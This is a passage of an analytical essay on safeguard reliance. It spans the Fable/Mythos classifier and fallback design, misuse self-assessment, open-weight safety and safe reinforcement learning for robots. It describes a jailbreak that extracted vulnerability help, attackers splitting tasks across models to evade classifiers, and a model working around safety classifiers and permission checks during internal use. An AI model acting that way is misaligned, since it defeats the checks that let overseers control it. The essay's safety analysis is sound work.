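The card reports a similar effect on behaviour in general. Anthropic ran an automated audit in which other models probed for bad conduct in Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks and Mythos 5.1 without them. Fable scored slightly worse because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. Anthropic notes, however, that the fallback models are less able to give dangerous help.

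### Changes after the release

The first change concerned a hidden safeguard. The original *System Card* for Fable 5, as quoted by a forum user, described measures that made the model less effective at helping to build advanced AI systems and that, unlike the other safeguards, would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records a revision on 11 June, two days after publication. According to the fuller changelog in a copy of the card, *claude fable 5*, the safeguard now switches to an Opus model, which makes it the same kind of safeguard as the others.

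The revision matters to anyone measuring reliance. Users can count visible fallbacks, complain about mistaken ones and leave them out of a comparison. If a hidden safeguard weakens an answer, an outside tester would mistake the result for an error by the model.

Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide a way to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June, the date given in *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Bike4Mind's archive page for the system card. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day.

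Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable returned with a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding. The company maintained that the jailbreak had not exposed any hacking ability unique to its strongest models.

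A fault in one safeguard left every user without access for about 19 days. Availability calculations usually count the minutes when a filter is down, but if a release depends on that filter, they should also allow for weeks when people no longer trust it.

### What the classifiers cost users

At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic said that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. The company had set the classifiers to be cautious so that it could release the model sooner, and it acknowledged that they would catch harmless requests.

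Fallbacks affect some users much more than the average suggests. A novelist might never see one, while a biologist would have seen one for most professional questions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions sent to Opus 4.8 "sometimes comically" broad. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August. Dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology remained blocked.

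Results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark published with the September models, indicate how much safeguards can lower a model's score. The benchmark has 66 technical tasks in areas such as physics simulation, formal proofs and the performance of graphics chips. paddo reproduces Anthropic's results of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. In a footnote, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". paddo does not list cybersecurity among the task areas, so these interventions appear to be false positives.

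The 5.1-point gap equals between three and four tasks. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so if the errors were independent, the gap would be about 1.8 times its own standard error. Its exact size is therefore uncertain. The explanation for the gap is more certain, because the weights are identical and Anthropic can see which tasks triggered the classifiers.

The November versions keep the same design. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model and says the company has recently expanded the programmes through which organisations can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz's review of the new system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), likewise finds that they differ only in Mythos's more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

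According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged requests about cybersecurity currently go to Opus 4.8 and those about biology go to the newer Opus 5. Developers who connect their own software to the model have to configure the fallback themselves. On a different benchmark of scientific tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The 0.7-point gap is encouraging, but it cannot show how much the classifiers improved because the benchmark changed.

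### Asking the model to report misuse

Anthropic has since added a layer that uses the model to check its own conversations, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking the model to assess the safety of the conversation. The model states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether the model refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

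On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations. The detection rates are based on the stronger classifier's labels, so they do not count any harmful conversation that both systems missed.

A false-positive rate of 1% produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the method would correctly flag 780 conversations in a million and wrongly flag about 9,990, so only 7% of its flags would be right.

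Flags are more useful when they are combined across a whole account. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, Anthropic groups flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious ones to its safety team. If false flags occurred independently, a customer with 20 harmless conversations a day would get three or more flags in a day about once in 1,000 days, while a customer with 20 harmful conversations in a day would almost certainly get that many. In practice, false flags are not fully independent, since a security researcher might set off many in one afternoon.

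The method needs little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. 凤凰网 puts the increase at under 2%, compared with nearly a quarter for some separate classifiers. The method also works better with larger models. At the same false-positive rate, the smallest of four models tested caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%. The method has already found serious abuse, including a single customer with more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse.

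Self-assessment is much less effective at blocking attacks immediately. When Anthropic tested it for this purpose, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. Blocking shows attackers which wording failed, so they can try another, while silent flagging doesn't reveal this. The layer therefore limits how long misuse can continue but does not prevent the first harmful answer.

A model's self-assessment is also less independent than a separate classifier. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that if a prompt has persuaded the model to cooperate, the same model must also judge that prompt. A small external classifier understands less of the conversation, but the prompt has not already persuaded it. In layered-protection terms, the model and its self-assessment have a common cause of failure. The probe in the real-time system may share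 some of this weakness, because it reads the activity of the model it guards.

### Has the model learned to rely on its safeguards?

The on/off test requires results for the model without its safeguards, and the 5.1 card provides several. The table compares Mythos 5.1 with three other Claude models, all tested without the classifiers that normally protect them. Sonnet 5 roughly represents a less protected model, because none of its requests fell back in the first coding-attack test described above.

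| Test without production classifiers | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to single harmful requests | 97.1% | 94.7% | 96.3% | 96.7% |
| Refusals of malicious coding requests | 90.7% | 90.3% | 83.6% | 90.7% |
| Refusals of malicious computer-use tasks | 85.7% | 85.7% | 93.8% | 84.7% |

A model that relied on its safeguard as completely as the brake-reliant car does would refuse almost no malicious requests. Mythos 5.1 refused about nine in ten malicious coding requests, including requests for malware, which is about the same as Sonnet 5, so it does not rely completely on its safeguard.

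A smaller effect from the classifiers remains possible. Mythos 5.1 gave harmful responses to single requests more often than Mythos 5 did. If the classifiers had caused this, the decline should appear mainly in the areas they cover. Most of the shortfall compared with Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, which are not among the areas Anthropic listed for fallback at launch. In longer conversations, however, Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on biological weapons, which the classifiers do cover, as well as on surveillance and violent extremism, which they do not appear to cover. These results do not clearly establish whether the classifiers contributed to the decline.

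How the model was trained also matters. In the robot experiments, the learner came to rely on the filter because the filter's corrections changed the rewards the learner received. The 5.1 card's short account of training mentions classification only as a way of filtering data. Training for self-assessment seems unlikely to have the same effect. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic first trained the model only on its assessments, excluding its ordinary answers, and then scored the assessments for accuracy and format. Neither stage rewarded the model for giving a harmful answer and then reporting it.

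Developers can create a similar dependence even when the training algorithm does not. When Anthropic found that the model had become worse in some long conversations, it noted that the safeguards applied in normal use would help make up for this. That judgement is reasonable for one release, but if a company made it about every release, the model could gradually lose its own resistance while tests of the complete system still looked good. Publishing results for the model alone, as Anthropic does, makes this decline visible.

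Anthropic's monitoring also found rare cases of the opposite problem, where the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks during internal use. These cases, together with those where it started helper agents without permission checks, made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. A component that relies on its safeguard lets the safeguard correct it, while these cases look more like Langlois and Everitt's agents that learned to get past a supervisor.

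A firmer answer would need a control, a second model trained in the same way by a company that never planned to use the classifiers. Nobody is likely to pay for one at this scale. The available evidence shows that the release decision relies heavily on the safeguards, but it gives no clear sign that the model itself relies on them.

### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers and decide whether to keep the safeguards. Three companies have dealt with this in different ways.

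The Chinese company DeepSeek published safety results for its reasoning model R1 with and without what it calls a risk control system, which screens conversations on the company's own service. In the 2025 *Nature* version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek rated the model alone as moderately safe, roughly level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated its safety with the risk control system as superior. Only the first rating applies to someone who downloads the weights and adds no safeguard.

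Meta's model card for Llama 3.1, published in 2024, says that large language models "are not designed to be deployed in isolation" and should be part of a system with further guardrails. Meta also publishes suitable guardrails, including a classifier called Llama Guard, but relies on people it may never meet to install them. It can make installation easy, but it cannot measure how often they leave the guardrails out.

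OpenAI assumed that the safeguards would be missing when it assessed gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. The 2025 model card warns that determined attackers could retrain the models to ignore their refusals, and that OpenAI could not then add protection or withdraw access. OpenAI therefore retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It released gpt-oss after finding that even this retrained version did not reach its threshold for high risk. The card adds that some developers will need their own safeguards to match the protection of OpenAI's hosted services.

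OpenAI's test covers what a model could do with its safeguard off. Fable 5 would probably fail it, since Anthropic says the model could cause serious damage without safeguards. Theft is also a greater danger for Fable than for a model that is safe to publish, because anyone who copied the weights would have Mythos without the classifiers or the fallback model.

### Should safety be in the weights or around them?

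In the 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, such as in the email systems that scan for fraudulent messages. Whether an answer is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether the sender will use it for marketing or fraud. They compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad purposes.

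A test of Fable 5.1 supports their point about context. The security firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get working attacks on known software flaws and never got one from Fable alone. In four sessions, the testers succeeded by dividing the work into requests that each looked harmless and using a second, weaker model for the critical steps. Fable never saw the target or the overall aim, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim.

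Fable's classifiers had no more information than Fable did. Moving a judgement outside the model helps only if the outside system has information the model lacks. Anthropic's nightly review has such information because it compares many conversations from the same organisation, while a filter that reads one conversation at a time has much less.

People who want safety in the model's weights can reply that some information is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. Detailed help with a biological weapon is unacceptable in any context, so a model that cannot or will not provide it is safer wherever it runs. They can add that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about people misusing a model, and is weaker when the danger comes from the model's own actions, as when an agent works around a permission check. An outside safeguard is then harder to trust, because the model may be acting against it.

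Safety trained into a model's weights is also vulnerable, because someone with the weights can train the refusals away, as the gpt-oss card acknowledges. For an open-weight model, neither a refusal nor an optional filter will stop a determined and skilled user. The remaining protections are the limits of the model's capabilities and defences elsewhere in society.

A company that hosts a model controls both its training and its classifiers, so it does not have to choose between them. Fable 5.1's training did not make it refuse any of the harmless but sensitive requests in one of Anthropic's tests, while the classifiers lowered its score on a benchmark with no apparent hacking tasks. These tests measure different things, but they suggest that trained refusals interfere little with legitimate use. However, the model failed to refuse about one in ten malicious coding requests, which is too many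 for a model this capable to be released without classifiers.

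## Training a component to stay safe without its safeguard

Engineers sometimes want a safeguard during training but cannot run it afterwards. It may need more computing power than a robot carries, or information that exists only in the simulator. The finished component then has to be safe on its own, so training has to penalize unsafe proposals, which normally go unpenalized when a filter blocks them.

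### Charging for interventions

The simplest method subtracts something from the reward whenever the filter changes an action. In a form close to the one Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use, the new reward is

*R*′ = *R* − *w* *P*(*a*, φ(*s*, *a*))

where *a* is the proposed action, φ(*s*, *a*) is the action the filter executes and *w* is a weight. With a fixed cost, *P* is 1 whenever the two actions differ. With a proportional cost, *P* grows with the size of the correction, usually as its square.

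The speed controller's filter reduces every proposal above 1 to 1. With a fixed penalty and a weight of 1, proposals of 1.2 and 5 both lose 1 point, so the learner gets no signal that 1.2 is closer to being safe. With a squared penalty, 1.2 loses 0.04 and 5 loses 16, so any small reduction from 5 improves the reward, which restores the signal that action aliasing removes. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which proportional penalties often worked better than fixed penalties or none. They add that a penalty in the reward also enters the estimate of future reward, so the policy learns to avoid situations that lead to corrections later.

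A squared penalty is very small just beyond the limit, however. Suppose the reward equals the executed speed and proposals vary randomly around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.5. With a penalty weight of 1, training settles at a mean of about 1.06, still unsafe without the filter. With a weight of 10, it settles at about 0.5, half the permitted speed. The weight therefore needs tuning, and Markgraf and colleagues found that a large one could badly hurt performance on their pendulum task. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that no weight guarantees a policy that always proposes safe actions. Consistent with this, penalties in the docking and Snake experiments reduced reliance but did not reliably remove it.

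### SAILR: ending the episode at the first intervention

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) penalized interventions much more heavily. When the learner proposes an unsafe action in their method, SAILR, a backup policy takes over and brings the system to safety. The learner's data leaves out what the backup policy does and records the episode as ending with a reward of −1.

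Ordinary rewards in SAILR lie between 0 and 1, and a real failure earns 0, so the fixed penalty for an intervention makes it worse for the learner than a crash. The barrier car could no longer gain by driving at full speed until the brake took over, because it would also lose all the reward it could have earned afterwards.

SAILR decides when to intervene by comparing two risks. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the estimated probability of eventual failure if the system takes action *a* now and follows the backup policy from then on, with later failures counting for less. The *advantage* of the action is

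*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, backup)

and the backup takes over when *A* exceeds a threshold η. Suppose η is 0.05. If accelerating carries a 10% risk of a crash and braking 2%, the backup takes over. On sheet ice, where the risks might be 62% and 60%, it does not, because braking would hardly help. A rule that limited the total risk would intervene on the ice anyway and stop the learner from exploring there for almost no benefit.

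Wagener and colleagues proved a limit on the failure probability during training:

*Q*(start, backup) + (η + σ)/(1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and σ allows for risk estimates that are too optimistic. If the policy is deployed without the backup, the limit rises by ε, which is how far the learned policy's score falls below the best possible score in the modified problem.

The deployment guarantee depends on the learning algorithm coming very close to the best possible total reward. If γ is 0.99 and the risk estimates are sound, a threshold of 0.0001 adds at most one percentage point to the backup's own risk. But with that γ, the total reward can be as high as 100, and a shortfall of 0.05 can add as much as five percentage points of risk. Engineers rarely know how close a neural network has come to the best possible total reward.

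Performance depends on how often the best policy would have triggered the backup. If that probability is *p*, the learned policy can fall short of the best one by up to 2*p*/(1 − γ) + ε. With the same discount, a *p* of 1% allows a loss of 2 points out of 100, and a *p* of 10% allows 20. An over-cautious safeguard keeps lowering performance after engineers remove it, because the component has learned to avoid everything the safeguard blocked.

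The guarantees also require that the learner always has at least one action that doesn't trigger the backup. Otherwise, the best policy in the modified problem may collect reward on the way to a state where every action triggers the backup.

How safe a component is without its safeguard can depend on which safeguard it trained with. In one experiment, a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah earned reward for speed but had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A safeguard that used a simple prediction of the height after the next action prevented every violation in training, but the finished policy was consistently unsafe without it. Safeguards that planned several steps ahead produced policies that were safe without them. Wagener and colleagues think the simple rule probably left the robot in states with no permitted action.

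### CBF-RL: a filter and a safety reward together

*CBF-RL* uses a *control barrier function*, written *h*, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary with unsafe ones. Its filter lets *h* fall by no more than α*h* per second. If *h* is the distance to an obstacle in metres and α is 3, a robot half a metre away may approach at up to 1.5 m/s, but one 10 centimetres away is limited to 0.3 m/s.

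The reward includes one penalty for exceeding this limit and another for the size of the filter's correction. The second penalty levels off at 1 so that very large corrections do not destabilise training.

A policy trained with both the filter and a safety reward succeeded in 92.7% of layouts without the filter, compared with 38.7% for a policy trained with the filter alone. Most of that improvement seems to come from the reward. A policy trained with the reward and no filter succeeded in 91.9%, and over 1,000 layouts the difference between 92.7% and 91.9% could be chance. The filter more clearly sped up learning and prevented safety violations during training. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the combined method succeeded in 91.7% of layouts, compared with 87.6% for the reward alone.

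They also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which then climbed stairs with 30-centimetre steps without a filter. The filter in the simulator used the position of the next stair. The real robot could not see the stairs and adjusted its footsteps using only its sense of its own joints and movement, so it would have needed extra sensors to run the same filter.

### Copying the filter's answers

The 2026 study by Gadipudi and colleagues extends filter-free deployment to teams of robots. Simulated robots start on a circle and cross to the opposite side, past obstacles and each other. During training, one central filter uses information about the whole scene to correct all the robots' actions together. In deployment, each robot acts on its own, using only what it senses nearby.

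The standard algorithm, SAC, collided in 98% of episodes without the filter because of action aliasing. The filter had made every dangerous proposal harmless, so nothing stopped the policy from drifting towards unsafe proposals that its critic overrated.

The replacement algorithm, *implicit Q-learning*, never asks the critic about an action that no robot has executed:

1. The learner stores the action the filter executed.
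2. The critic estimates how good that action was. A second network estimates the value of each situation, giving more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones.
3. The policy copies the executed actions, favouring those that did better than the second network's estimate. Steps where the filter made a correction count up to six times as much.

This cut collisions to 8%. The policy still lacked near-collision experience, so the researchers used *distillation*, training it to copy the filter's outputs.

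At each update, the training program assembles 256 situations. About 40% are artificial, with robots less than 0.6 metres from an obstacle, a wall or another robot and heading towards it. The rest come from stored experience, and the program shifts the robots' positions at random in half of these. It then gives the filter a simple goal-seeking command for each situation and trains the policy to produce the filter's corrected version of that command. No robot moves during this training, so it causes no collisions.

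### From training loss to a limit on violations

Gadipudi and colleagues proved that copying the filter closely limits how far a robot can go wrong. The simplest case is a robot whose speed the policy sets directly. Let ν be the amount by which its approach speed exceeds the filter's limit. After a time step Δ*t*,

*h*<sub>next</sub> ≥ (1 − αΔ*t*)*h* − Δ*t* ν

If ν never exceeds some value *m*, a robot that starts safe always keeps *h* at or above −*m*/α. The errors do not build up, because once the robot is inside the safety margin, *h* is negative and the filter's limit becomes a required retreat speed that increases the further in the robot goes.

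In the experiments, α was 3 and the margin around obstacles was 7.5 centimetres. A robot could therefore exceed the limit by less than 0.225 m/s at every step without ever touching an obstacle. For obstacles and walls, ν is no larger than the difference between the policy's action and the filter's output, and distillation reduces this difference.

That covers only the situations used for distillation. To extend the result to deployment, the proof assumes that the robots encounter each kind of situation at most *C* times as often as distillation sampled it. The probability of hitting a given obstacle at any one step is then at most *C* times the average of ν², divided by 0.225².

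The resulting limit is too loose to certify a robot. One of the audited policies had a typical ν of 0.05 m/s. With *C* equal to 1, the limit is about 5% per step, which adds up to more than 100% after about 20 steps, or one second of motion. The policy actually collided in 0.7% of episodes.

The coverage assumption weakened when the researchers moved the same policy from a team of five to a team of 16. Its typical ν rose from 0.05 to 0.17 m/s and its collision rate from 0.7% to 16.3%. Its training loss was the same in both cases, so it did not reflect these increases. For robots that control their acceleration, as in the results below, the proof has an extra error term that can use up most of the margin, so the researchers relied on tests.

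### Results with and without crowding

With local sensing, the distilled policies had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, 300 in each of six settings. The table shows results for the three settings with acceleration control, alongside those for a version of CBF-RL that the researchers adapted for teams. No policy had a filter during these tests.

| Robots and obstacles | Distilled policy: collisions | Distilled policy: goals reached | CBF-RL: collisions | CBF-RL: goals reached |
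|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 robot, 4 obstacles | 0% | 100% | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 3 robots, 2 obstacles | 0% | 100% | 22.7% | 99.3% |
| 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 0% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 11.4% |

CBF-RL was a weak comparison in the last setting because it reached at most 13% of goals even with its filter on. Its reward penalises approaching any limit too fast, and every route through a crowded crossing comes close to one.

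Policies trained with three robots stayed collision-free in teams of up to eight, but collisions returned in larger teams. With random starting points and goals, 3.3% of episodes with 20 robots had a collision. When 16 robots crossed the circle at once, 7% of episodes had one.

The researchers also flew the policies on real Crazyflie drones, three or five at a time, and 17 of 18 flights ended without contact. In the remaining flight, two drones met in a narrow opening and the policy steered them into each other. One failure in 18 flights is consistent with a true failure rate between about 0.1% and 27%.

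### What independence costs

Distillation requires extra computation during training. The program queries the filter 512 times for each step the robots take. At 0.4 milliseconds a query, this adds about 0.2 seconds per step. That delay is acceptable in a simulator, and the extra computation ends when training does.

Finding the right situations is harder. Gadipudi and colleagues could generate near-collisions easily because they knew that danger meant being close to something and moving towards it. But they did not include crowds of 16, and the policy failed in those crowds. Designers who can't list the dangerous situations in advance can't be sure that distillation has covered them.

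Independence also involves a trade between completing the task and staying safe in unfamiliar conditions. The researchers varied how strongly training favoured copying the filter over earning reward:

| Weight on copying the filter | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.9% | 0% | 36.0% |
| 25 | 94.7% | 0% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 93.4% | 0% | 7.0% |
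| 100 | 93.3% | 0% | 1.3% |

A team that tested with only three robots would choose the lowest weight, since that policy reaches the most goals and looks as safe as the others. In a crowd, it would be by far the most dangerous. A filter left on would keep checking each new situation, whereas a distilled policy has to generalise from those it was trained on.

### When the filter itself is too expensive

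The central filter must consider every pair of robots, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of robots, from 3 pairs for three robots to 190 for 20. The filter's computation took 0.3 milliseconds for three robots and 16.9 for 20, while each robot's own policy took 0.6 milliseconds regardless of team size.

In a small team, the filter runs faster than the policy, so computing time alone is no reason to remove the filter. Even with 20 robots, it finishes within the 50 milliseconds between decisions. If its computing time keeps growing in proportion to the number of robot pairs, it would take the full 50 milliseconds at about 34 robots. Communication may become a problem sooner, because the filter needs every robot's position and proposed action before it can start, while the distilled policy needs no messages.

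Carr and colleagues suggest two other reasons to remove a shield after training. The shield may be over-cautious for a task where violations are unfortunate but not critical, or engineers may want to verify the neural network formally, which is simpler without a shield.

### Keeping the safeguard as well

Training a component to stay safe without its safeguard is not a reason to remove the safeguard if it can run in deployment. With its filter on, the CBF-RL policy succeeded in 99.0% of layouts, so the filter cut its failures from 7.3% to 1.0%. The policy that had learned to rely on the filter succeeded in 98.8%, so on this task, learning to be safe alone did not measurably lower the success rate while the filter worked. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also advise against removing the filter, even after training with a penalty for corrections, because doing so would also remove the safety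 guarantee.

A distilled policy and its original filter provide less protection together than they appear to, because the policy learned its safe behaviour from the filter's outputs. If the filter overestimates the robot's braking ability, for example, the policy has probably learned the same error. Distillation protects against the filter's absence but not against its errors. To protect against both, engineers would need a second safeguard that uses a different model or different sensors.

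When the full filter is too slow, robots can still use part of it. Each robot can calculate ν for its own actions from what it senses, without solving the joint problem. For speed-controlled robots, Gadipudi and colleagues proved that no two will collide if each keeps its share of the excess below a fixed limit, which was 0.3 m/s with their settings. They plan to monitor this share during operation to find situations that need more distillation. A robot could also slow down when its share approaches the limit.

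## Calculating whether reliance is worth it

Training a component to manage without its safeguard usually has a drawback, such as lower performance or extra computation. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often the safeguard will be missing. The comparison of two cars with the automatic brake on and off can be turned into a calculation.

### The break-even share

Suppose engineers have trained a reliant component and a self-sufficient one. They score both with the safeguard on and off, using one measure that covers everything they care about. Let

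- *G* be how much better the reliant component scores with the safeguard on
- *L* be how much worse it scores with the safeguard off
- *q* be the share of operation in which the safeguard is off.

On average, reliance gains *G* in a share 1 − *q* of operation and loses *L* in the rest. It pays when

(1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*

which is the same as

*q* < *G*/(*G* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the *break-even share*. If *G* is 1 and *L* is 19, reliance is worth it as long as the safeguard is off less than 5% of the time. When *L* is much larger than *G*, the break-even share is close to *G*/*L*, so doubling the loss roughly halves it.

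The formula applies only when *G* and *L* are both positive. If *G* is negative and *L* is positive, the self-sufficient component is better in both cases, so reliance is never worth it.

### Break-even shares in Snake

The Snake experiment provides all four scores. The agent trained without a shield serves as the self-sufficient design. With the shield on, it averaged 95.97 points a game, while the agent penalised for blocked actions under the strict 1% shield averaged 97.50, so *G* is 1.53. With the shield off, the first agent averaged 78.13 and the second 60.28, so *L* is 17.85.

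| Training | *G* | *L* | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% shield, no penalty | −2.71 | 39.07 | Never pays |
| 1% shield, blocked actions penalised | 1.53 | 17.85 | 7.9% |
| 50% shield, blocked actions penalised | 0.92 | 33.08 | 2.7% |

The gains are small enough that they may be noise. A win and a loss differ by 200 points, so the scores of an agent that wins about 92% of its games have a standard deviation of roughly 55 points. With 1,000 games for each agent, *G* has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is larger than either positive gain in the table. For the penalised agent under the strict shield, the data are consistent with a break-even share of 26%, but also with reliance never being worthwhile. Confirming a gain of 1.53 would take about 10,000 games per agent, and even that would not show how much the result might change with a second training run.

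Counting wins instead of points reverses the order of the two penalised agents, with a break-even share of 6.0% for the strict shield and 8.5% for the permissive one. The losses are much clearer than the gains, since the loss of 17.85 points is about five times its standard error. On this evidence, a designer who plans to keep the shield should still choose the agent that Könighofer and colleagues trained without one.

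### What failing closed does to the calculation

If a reliant system stops whenever its safeguard is off, it avoids accidents but earns nothing during that time. A self-sufficient component could keep working, so *L* becomes everything it would have earned alone. In Snake, that raises *L* from 17.85 to 78.13 and lowers the break-even share under the strict shield from 7.9% to 1.9%.

Stopping when the shield fails makes things worse in Snake, because the reliant agent still earns 60.28 points a game without it. Failing closed is worthwhile only when running unprotected is worse than not running at all, as it is for the brake-reliant car.

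### Where an average misleads

The break-even share treats a large, rare loss as equivalent to many small ones. That is reasonable for a computer game, but not for an accident that kills someone or destroys the only machine. For irreversible harm, the designer should first set a maximum accident frequency *A*. If the component has an accident in a share *F* of its unprotected runs, and the safeguard prevents all accidents while it is on, then *q* can be at most *A*/*F*. The brake-reliant car crashes in every unprotected run, so a limit of one crash in 100,000 runs means the brake can be missing in at most one run in 100,000, however much time the car saves.

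An average value of *q* can also be misleading if the safeguard tends to be off when the component needs it. Suppose *G* is 1, *L* averages 20 and the safeguard is off in 1% of runs, well below the break-even share of 4.8%. If the whole loss comes from the 5% of runs that take place in fog, where *L* is 400, and the safeguard is off in 10% of those, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.1 × 400 = 2 per run, about twice the gain.

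An adversary can create the same problem deliberately. If a filter fails open on 0.1% of requests at random, an adversary who sends the same harmful request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one unfiltered answer, while one who finds a route with no filter needs only one request.

Often nobody knows *q*. If engineers check the safeguard at *n* random moments and find it working every time, they can be 95% confident that *q* is below about 3/*n*. Showing that *q* is below 5% takes about 60 checks, and below 0.1% about 3,000. These checks cannot rule out a future change, such as a new attack.

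The people who gain from reliance may not be the people it harms. With *G* at 1 and *L* at 19, the break-even share is 5% when everyone's losses count. A company that keeps the whole gain but bears only a tenth of the loss would calculate 34%. Including everyone's losses in *L* corrects this error, but the result can still be unfair to people who bear the risk and gain nothing. This unfairness is another reason to limit accidents directly, and to have someone other than the company set the limit.

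### A procedure for the decision

1. **Run the on/off test on both components.** Do enough runs to distinguish *G* from zero. If the gain is still unclear, choose the self-sufficient component.
2. **Estimate *q* for each route by which protection can be lost.** As an assumed example, suppose a safeguard develops one hidden fault a year that takes a week to find (1.9%), is off for maintenance for four hours a month (0.5%), and is missing from a route that carries 0.5% of the work. The total is about 3%. Finding the fault within a day would cut it to about 1.3%.
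3. **Compare *q* with the break-even share and with the accident limit.** Reliance has to pass both.
4. **Break the safeguard on purpose.** In a safe setting, check that the system notices and stops, if stopping is safer than carrying on.
5. **Track interventions in use.** A rise may mean that the component or its surroundings have changed. A sudden fall may mean that the safeguard has stopped detecting danger.
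6. **Decide whether anyone can run the component without its safeguard.** If they can, include those uses in *q*.

Any change to the component or the safeguard calls for a new on/off test. The robot policies in *Turning Safety into Competence* learned to work with one particular filter, so replacing it with a better one could still reduce their performance.

### Similar conditions in published safety cases

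A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help people cause large-scale harm. Its main claim is that expected harm stays below a threshold *T*. As with the accident limit above, the assistant's usefulness cannot compensate for exceeding *T*.

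Their argument includes several of the procedure's steps. The developer estimates the risk from a version of the model that answers every request, and then how much the safeguards reduce that risk. A separate claim is that the safeguards will stay in place and keep working throughout the model's deployment. The developer must also estimate how much risk would build up if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, and must be able to correct the problem before the total passes *T*.

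Clymer and colleagues assume, as a placeholder, that a correction takes one month. If such a failure happened once a year and lasted the full month, *q* would be 8.3%, slightly above the highest break-even share in the Snake table. A correction that took one day would reduce *q* to 0.3%. In their account, the developer also keeps testing after release, because safeguards can become less effective as more people try to evade them. If the forecast risk approaches the threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access.

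*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds the condition that a safety case should state what lies inside the system it covers, what it depends on but does not check, and how the system may change while the claim is in force. In its worked example, a robotics company takes responsibility for its own configured AI agent but not for the Gemini 2.5 model. A company whose component relies on another supplier's filter would have to list that filter as a dependency, which would make it harder to forget.

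Real safety cases can omit the information needed to list the ways protection could be lost. The outside reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to counter its creators' bias towards confirming their own case. Among other gaps, they found that the case did not adequately describe the AI system and its surroundings, including the mechanisms for overseeing it.

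### A docking spacecraft

In the docking study, the choice of agents to compare changes the answer enormously. The self-sufficient agents here are those trained without a safeguard but with a penalty for breaking the safety limits, and the reliant agents trained with a safeguard and no penalty. With PPO in two dimensions, success rates give these results:

| Safeguard | *G* | *L* | Break-even share |
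|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit simplex | 1.0 points | 58.6 points | 1.7% |
| Explicit ASIF | 27.4 points | 46.0 points | 37% |

Most of this difference comes from variation between the groups of self-sufficient agents that Hamilton and colleagues trained. Across all four groups, these agents succeeded in about 76% of runs, whether the safeguard was on or off. Using that average for both comparisons gives a break-even share of about 27% for each safeguard.

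Even a well-measured success rate would be the wrong basis for this decision, because it counts running out of time, after which an agent can try again, the same as crashing a spacecraft that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build and launch. With the implicit simplex safeguard off, the reliant agents failed in 65.9% of runs and the self-sufficient ones in 7.3%. The reliant agents' runs lasted 176 steps on average, against a limit of 1,000, so few of them can have run out of time.

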